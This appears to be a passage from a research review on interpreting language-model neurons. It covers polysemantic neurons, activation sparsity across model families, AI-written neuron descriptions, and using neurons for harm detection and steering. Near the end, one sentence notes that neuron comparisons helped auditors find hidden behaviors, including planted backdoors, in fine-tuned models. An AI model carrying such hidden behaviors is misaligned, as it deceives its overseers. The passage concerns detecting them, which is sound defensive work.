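According to Cammarata, some of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

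In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what neurons add to the output. Their results, like Arad and colleagues' work on latents, suggest that descriptions based only on inputs miss much of what a unit does. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

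In a follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons matter at once. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using a description, a judge could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would be active on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text. A description like "mentions of Colorado" would do well on such a test, as would descriptions of many latents from untrained networks. Their other test is more convincing because it involves the model's output. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

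inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. Larger models in a family needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, falling from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest also has far more neurons, so the number it needed was about twenty times as high. A person could understand every one of these neurons and still struggle to follow how they produce a single word. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents, however, so the problem may not be worse for neurons than for latents.

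Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the texts that activated them and what they added to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering the model with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, including planted backdoors.

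These results make neurons a natural baseline for new autoencoders. The comparison has to put the same effort into choosing a unit for each method, since the best of many thousands of neurons may do well on a small test by luck. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes Cammarata as finding that sparse autoencoders mostly rediscovered existing neurons. A researcher could check this for any useful latent by comparing its decoder direction with the neurons' output vectors and then running the same task with the closest neuron.
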